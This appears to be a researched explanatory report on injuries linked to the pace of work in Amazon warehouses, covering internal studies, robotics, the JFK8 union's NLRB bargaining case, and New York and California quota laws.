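In a job rotation trial at a Washington State warehouse from April to June 2021, musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50% when pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on other work. The average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. A trial like this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of injury records, though it covered only one building for about three months. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but it gave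 the committee nothing to connect this with the trial.

### The "frailty" analysis

Soteria's team later found that injuries rose with the work rate in robotic warehouses, and proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new pod of shelves reached a worker. Amazon had Core AI, another internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, check the work. Core AI came to the opposite conclusion, finding that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had roughly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers had less "intrinsic skill" and more "frailty", by which it meant a higher "intrinsic likelihood of injury". Amazon dropped the pilot on Core AI's advice.

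Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones, so it did not measure what happens when the same person has to speed up. Its data linked each worker's rate only to injuries on the same day, so someone who had slowed down because of an existing injury would look like a slow worker who then got hurt. One Pennsylvania worker told the committee that he went from 212 picks an hour to 55 after injuring his shoulder. Core AI acknowledged this problem. It also lacked data on the rates Amazon expected, and conceded that workers with high targets might rush and injure themselves more often.

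The criticism of Soteria still deserves some weight. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified that Soteria's analysts had not controlled for confounding factors, and he disputed that pausing discipline caused the fall in injuries. But Core AI evaluated only the proposal to slow the robots, not the proposals on discipline and time off, which leaders had rejected about two years before Core AI's report because of the effect on productivity.

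A third Amazon team compared injuries with productivity between January 2017 and April 2022. It found a strong correlation in robotic warehouses for smaller goods but little or none in several other types of building, and it could not explain the difference. An Amazon witness called the analysis unreliable because it did not account for changes over time or how long people had worked there.

Amazon publicly accused Sanders and his staff of relying on "the debunked Soteria analysis", according to Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024). "Debunked" is too strong because Core AI reviewed only part of the project. Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel also pointed to a Washington State judge's decision to throw out citations against the company for allegedly putting workers at risk of injury. As of October 2024, the state planned to appeal.

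### Project Elderwand

Around 2021 Amazon also studied how picking affected workers' backs in robotic warehouses. The study, Project Elderwand, set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000. All the pickers who spoke to the committee had targets above the limit.

The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The limit would also remove 19.1% of picks from an average shift, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. But it also estimated that every 100 additional picks raise injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that removing 458 picks would reduce the risk by only 3% or 4%. The committee does not mention the discrepancy. More picks meant more risk by either estimate, but the limit could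 reduce risk by much less than 19.1%.

The team wanted to enforce the limit by adapting software that already prompted workers to take a 30-second stretching or breathing break each hour. If a picker worked too fast, the software would stop assigning her items until she had rested. The team planned a first test to check whether this disrupted operations, and said in advance that the test would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon later told the committee that the software could not enforce the limit for technical reasons and that it had chosen other ways to reduce the risk. Amazon could also have lowered the target rates, which would not have required new software. The company kept the hourly prompts, although according to an internal document they had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries.

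### A survey of workers

In 2023, researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago published a survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 41% of whom said they had been injured while working there. Among those who usually felt pressed to work faster, the figure was 53%. Day (2023) reported in *Half of Amazon’s warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* that more than two-thirds of respondents had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion.

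The 41% is not comparable with a recordable rate of 6 or 7 per 100 because it covers a person's whole time at Amazon instead of one year. It can also include injuries that needed only first aid or that nobody reported, so it can capture some that the official logs miss. But people in pain may be more willing to fill in a survey about their work, and those who have been hurt may find the same target more stressful than before. The survey shows that pressure and injury are correlated, but it cannot show which came first.

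### Robots

In a conventional warehouse, a picker walks to each item. Robots that bring the shelves to the picker save her long walks and some heavy lifting, but also remove the pauses between picks. A 2020 investigation by the news organization Reveal, described by Carrier Management (2020), found that Amazon expected about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. Over nine working hours, that is about 900 picks in a traditional warehouse and up to 3,600 in a robotic one, which is nearly twice Elderwand's limit.

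Comparisons of injury rates at Amazon's robotic and non-robotic warehouses have given opposite results. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites the Strategic Organizing Center's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic facilities in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at non-robotic ones. Amazon's 2022 numbers, reported in GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient*, show a recordable injury rate 15% lower and a lost-time injury rate 18% lower at robotic sites. The two comparisons cover different years and use different measures, since the center counts light-duty cases as serious. Neither isolates the effect of the robots, because the buildings may also differ in size, staffing and the goods they handle.

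Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran made a more careful comparison, using annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers between 2016 and 2020. They classified an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work. Robotic centers had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). With those percentages, robots raise total injuries unless severe injuries were originally almost twice as common as non-severe ones.

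These two percentages are associations, and light duty makes them harder to interpret. If robotic centers can more easily give injured workers restricted jobs, some injuries will count as non-severe rather than severe even though the workers are just as badly hurt.

The researchers then tested whether the pace of work was responsible by looking at busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. They compared the rise in sprains and strains with the rise in cuts, bruises and fractures, and found that the difference was larger in robotic centers. This comparison rules out explanations that apply equally to both kinds of injury, such as a general influx of inexperienced staff. It is the study's best evidence that faster work around robots causes some of the additional injuries, though something else that strains workers' bodies in robotic centers at peak times could produce the same pattern.

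The researchers also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People in robotic centers described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, with expected pick rates two or three times as high in some cases. Some said they burned out or "zoned out".

Amazon's newer robots do different jobs. Robin and Cardinal sort and lift packages, and Proteus moves heavy carts. They could prevent injuries from lifting and pushing without changing how often a picker reaches into a shelf. The 2016–2020 records cannot show how well these robots prevent injuries, and Amazon's company-wide injury rates combine their effect with that of its other safety measures.

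## What have JFK8 workers and lawmakers done about the pace of work?

JFK8 opened on Staten Island in September 2018. In November 2019, more than 600 of its workers signed a petition asking for longer breaks and better public transport to the warehouse. Breaks are tied to pace because a worker who gets back late to her station may have idle time on her record.

Around the same time, the community group Make the Road drew attention to injuries at JFK8. It calculated about 15.2 recordable cases per 100 employees in 2018, roughly three times the usual warehouse rate, according to Politico New York's *Dozens of elected officials urge Amazon to improve Staten Island worker conditions*. The number came from Amazon's filings with OSHA. But JFK8 was open for only the last four months of that year, which included the holiday rush, and everybody was new to the building.

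### From the pandemic to the strike

Covid soon became the main complaint. On March 21, 2020, Christian Smalls, a JFK8 worker, complained to the state health department about crowding, poor cleaning and infected colleagues coming in and out, according to Michigan Public (2020). He helped lead a walkout later that month, and Amazon fired him. The company said he had broken its social distancing rules and denied punishing him for protesting. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, called the firing disgraceful.

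Amazon later argued in a court filing that its precautions went far beyond what the law required. It had staggered shifts, rearranged break rooms and workstations, and had given everyone masks in April 2020. The masks came after the walkout, but American health officials also began recommending them that month, so the protest may not have been the reason.

Some Amazon warehouse workers wanted lower speed quotas during the pandemic so they would have time to wash their hands. Amazon had paused discipline for slow work that March, but not everyone at JFK8 knew.

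Smalls later led the Amazon Labor Union (ALU), a new union with no parent organization. It won the election at JFK8 in the spring of 2022 but lost one at LDJ5, a smaller Amazon site nearby, a few weeks later. In 2024 the ALU joined the Teamsters, one of the country's largest unions.

That December, Amazon workers at several sites in New York City went on strike. Their demands included fair pay, safe work and job security, according to QNS (2024), a local news site in Queens. Safe work can include a slower pace, but the strikers were also trying to get Amazon to negotiate over their other demands.

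The Amazon Labor Union's undated *Safety Bill of Rights* is more specific. It calls for guaranteed rest breaks when workers need them and an end to "illegal productivity quotas" and "punitive tracking systems". These follow demands about understaffing, broken equipment, heat, air quality and the treatment of injured or pregnant workers. Several of these problems make each other worse. When a shift is understaffed, each worker has more to do, and a jammed machine can ruin a packer's rate.

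The document's demands also include job rotation, which halved musculoskeletal injuries in Amazon's trial in Washington State, and more light duty. Light duty is a slightly awkward demand for the labor movement, because its researchers treat Amazon's high number of light-duty cases as evidence of how many people get hurt. Both positions can be right, since an injured worker is better off with easier tasks than with no work, but would be better off uninjured.

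### The 13,000 disciplinary notices

Amazon issued 13,000 "disciplines" at JFK8 in the year ending April 2020, when the building had about 5,300 workers. Truthout's *In a Year, Amazon Disciplined Workers 13,000 Times at Now-Unionized Warehouse*, which retells a Reuters investigation, puts the average at about 2.5 per worker. The real average was probably lower because, with turnover, more than 5,300 people must have worked there over the year.

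The total counts notices, not dismissals, and one person may have received several. Many of the notices had nothing to do with speed. Amazon said that most concerned attendance, such as taking too long a break, and that its productivity goals were fair. If most did concern attendance, fewer than 6,500 were for slow work, mistakes and everything else combined. The categories overlap, though. A worker who returns late from a break may be written up for attendance because the break room is a long walk away.

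Some workers received notices for small infractions. One had reached 94% of the expected rate. Another, in New York, had made four picking errors in a week while picking more than 15,800 items correctly, or about one mistake in 4,000. A worker in New Jersey got a notice for six minutes off task. Under JFK8's 2019 guidelines, the first written warning came only at 30 minutes, so either New Jersey had stricter rules or this notice was milder than a written warning.

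Two other warehouses had very different totals:

| Warehouse | Workers | Notices in the year to April 2020 | Notices per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | about 4,200 | more than 15,000 | about 3.5 |
| JFK8, New York | about 5,300 | 13,000 | about 2.5 |
| North Haven, Connecticut | about 4,800 | more than 5,000 | about 1 |

JFK8 was not the strictest of the three warehouses, so frequent discipline alone doesn't explain why its workers formed a union. The gap in discipline between Robbinsville and North Haven suggests that local managers matter a good deal, though the buildings may have differed in the work they did or in how many new workers they had.

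These records became public through National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) cases against Amazon. One concerned Gerald Bryson, who had received a warning for counting errors in 2018. "You're sitting there worried about whether you're going to have a job tomorrow," he told Reuters. Amazon fired him after he helped lead a walkout in April 2020. According to Truthout, the NLRB found the firing illegal and ordered Amazon in April 2022 to rehire him and pay his lost wages.

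Truthout doesn't connect Bryson's dismissal to his errors. But detailed monitoring could make retaliation easier to hide. When most workers have a late break or a few mistakes on file, an employer who wants to get rid of an organizer can usually find something to cite. Investigators can use the same files to expose retaliation by checking whether the employer fired other workers with similar records.

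Monitoring may discourage organizing even if nobody is fired. The Missouri workers who filed a charge in 2024 said that constant tracking made it hard to talk to each other about quotas and safety. The NLRB's two main rulings on Staten Island in 2026 don't settle whether monitoring has this effect. In February, the board ruled in Amazon's favor over a meeting where the company argued against the union. Amazon was allowed to tell workers there about benefits it had already announced, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Amazon Dodges Leftover Claims in Staten Island Labor Dispute* (2026). The April ruling concerned Amazon's refusal to bargain.

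### Does Amazon have to bargain?

The NLRB says that it does. Amazon has appealed, and JFK8 workers still have no contract.

On April 2, 2022, the day after the vote count, the union asked Amazon to negotiate. An NLRB regional director certified the union as the workers' representative in January 2023, and the board refused to review that decision in August 2024. On April 1, 2026, the board's three members ruled in *Amazon.com Services LLC and Amazon Labor Union* (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, 2026) that Amazon had broken the law since April 2022 by refusing to bargain, and ordered it to bargain if the union asked.

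American employers usually get a union election before a judge by refusing to bargain, because they can't appeal directly against the certification. The employer has to wait for the NLRB to find the refusal illegal, then challenge that finding in court. Amazon's lawyer told the agency in January 2023 that the company planned to do this. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can Contest NYC Union in Court After NLRB Decision* (2026) explains that the ruling therefore also gave Amazon the finding it needed to go to court.

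The Teamsters said in a statement carried by The Stand's *Amazon Teamsters win first bargaining order against company* (2026) that JFK8 workers were the first to force Amazon to recognize their union. That was premature, because Amazon went on contesting the election. They also mentioned a smaller and more immediate gain, a settlement with the union in which Amazon agreed to stop deducting time from workers' leave balances when they strike.

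Amazon argues that both the union and NLRB officials improperly influenced the vote. Among other things, it objects that board members authorized a request for a court injunction over JFK8 shortly before the election. It says those members should have recused themselves from the bargaining case, but the board disagreed. In a separate suit, which a federal court in Texas transferred to one in Washington, D.C., Amazon argues that the NLRB's structure and some of its remedies are unconstitutional.

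The 2026 order adds little to the evidence on whether the election was fair. Two of the three members, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, had not taken part in the earlier proceedings and gave no opinion on whether the certification was correct. They agreed only that Amazon had raised no new issue it could still argue at this stage.

Amazon also argues that workers don't need the union. A spokesperson told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the company already provides much of what the union wants, including safe workplaces, competitive pay and health benefits from the first day. Average pay for US warehouse and transportation staff is more than $23 an hour, or $30 with benefits, and in 2026 Amazon cut the cost of its entry-level health plan to $5 a week. This is a reasonable answer to the demands about pay, but it doesn't address quotas or tracking.

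The appeal is before the Fifth Circuit, a federal court based in New Orleans. Amazon and its opponents wanted different courts, and Amazon won the lottery that decided between them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Lottery Win Puts N.Y. Union Challenge in Fifth Circuit* (2026). The court has a reputation for hostility to federal agencies, although the NLRB won 62% of the challenges to its decisions there in the previous five years. The union accused Amazon of "blatant forum shopping" in May, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services v. NLRB* (2026), and the NLRB asked to move the case to New York. A divided panel refused on June 8 without giving reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Challenge to NYC Union Victory Stays in Fifth Circuit* (2026).

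The NLRB has since urged the judges to reject the appeal, arguing that Amazon distorts the evidence about the election (Law360, *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

Delay costs Amazon very little. The board ordered it to bargain and to post a notice in the building for 60 days, but not to compensate workers for the years without negotiations. David Prouty, the third member, wanted to order compensation for any economic harm that workers could prove, but his colleagues followed a 1970 precedent that rules this out. The board did protect the union by starting the initial period of its certification only when Amazon begins to bargain in good faith, because that period could otherwise have run out during the appeal.

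Even if Amazon loses, it won't have to slow the work down. The order covers "terms and conditions of employment", so the union could bring up work rates, breaks and discipline for idle time. Amazon would have to negotiate in good faith but could still reject the union's proposals. The bargaining unit leaves out seasonal and temporary employees, so a contract might not cover many of the people who work through the holiday rush.

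### How quota laws work

New York State Senator Jessica Ramos introduced a bill on warehouse work quotas on April 29, 2022, the last day of voting at the union's second warehouse, according to her office (Ramos, 2022, *NY State Labor Chairs Introduce the Warehouse Worker Protection Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Warehouse Worker Protection Act that December, and it took effect in June 2023.

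The law requires employers to tell workers in writing what their quotas are and what can happen if they miss them, but it does not ban quotas or set a maximum speed. Teamsters (2022), who helped draft it, say it also keeps quotas from interfering with restroom use or legally protected breaks. Workers can complain to the state labor department, and Newsday published a link to the complaint form when the law took effect.

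The break rule can limit speed indirectly. The packer near St. Louis whose target was 80 boxes an hour had about eight seconds to spare on each box, or less than 11 minutes an hour. A ten-minute trip to the restroom would use up nearly all of that, and any problem with a machine would then put her behind. If she worked in New York, she could argue that the quota was illegal because it left no time for the restroom. Her employer might reply that it judges her over a whole week, so one slow hour hardly matters.

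Disclosure works less well when a company ranks its workers, as Amazon does each week, because a packer can know the ranking rule and still not know how fast to work. A quota law is more useful against the whiteboards and hourly targets workers described to the Senate committee, if the state treats those targets as quotas.

An early version of the New York law seems to have been more ambitious. The text in the New York State Senate's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* has sections on an injury reduction program and on workers' right to sue. It recommends ergonomics programs, in which employers involve workers in studying how the job strains their bodies and fixing the causes.

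New York dealt with injury prevention in a second law, the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act. Hochul signed it on December 22, 2024, during the strike, and it took effect in June 2025. QNS reported that one in nine of the state's warehouse workers gets hurt each year. That rate is more than twice the national warehouse average. The coalition behind the bill said injuries had risen by 30% in one year.

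### California's fines and the federal bill

California passed a similar quota law before New York did and has used it against Amazon. In May 2024 the state's labor commissioner fined the company $4.7 million over its warehouse in Moreno Valley and $1.2 million over one in Redlands, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024, so the fines come to about $2,000 per worker.

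Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas and evaluates people over a long period against the performance of the whole site. The case is therefore an important test of whether a comparison with colleagues counts as a quota. If it doesn't, a company could avoid much of the law by replacing its targets with rankings. Amazon had appealed the fines and was waiting for a hearing when KQED reported them that June. By then, states including New York, Oregon and Washington had adopted similar rules.

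Senator Ed Markey introduced a federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act in May 2024. As The Nation described it, the bill would have required employers to be more open about quotas and banned them from tracking the seconds between a worker's scans, which Amazon calls takt time. The state laws let companies keep collecting this figure. The bill would also have let OSHA write and enforce ergonomic standards, which had long required permission from Congress. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

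### The state investigation

The ALU says New York's two laws have changed little at JFK8. On October 6, 2026, a coalition of labor and community groups asked the state labor department to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). The department opened an investigation into JFK8 in early November, according to Open Society Foundations' *After Injuries, Amazon Union Members Win a State Investigation into Their Warehouse*.

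Open Society Foundations, which helps fund the union's campaign, published its article on December 2. The department does not seem to have announced the investigation, so it is unclear which rules the inspectors are examining or what period they will cover. Workers told the foundation that Amazon had sidestepped one of the laws and ignored the other. One way to sidestep the first would be to deny having fixed quotas.

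Wajdy Bzezi has worked at JFK8 since 2018. In 2024 his right hand began to hurt from grabbing items off a metal shelf and hitting the shelf's hard surface. One morning he couldn't open the hand, and a doctor diagnosed trigger finger, in which a tendon catches and the finger locks in place. He couldn't work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments. In 2018 the Guardian wrote about injured workers in Texas who had also lost their homes.

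Bzezi is now back at JFK8, lifting heavy totes. He says Amazon has refused him shorter shifts, and his hand still locks on some mornings. His account isn't enough to tell whether Amazon broke either law. The inspectors would also need to know what Amazon told him about his quota, how fast he was working when he got hurt, and what the company had done to make the job safer.
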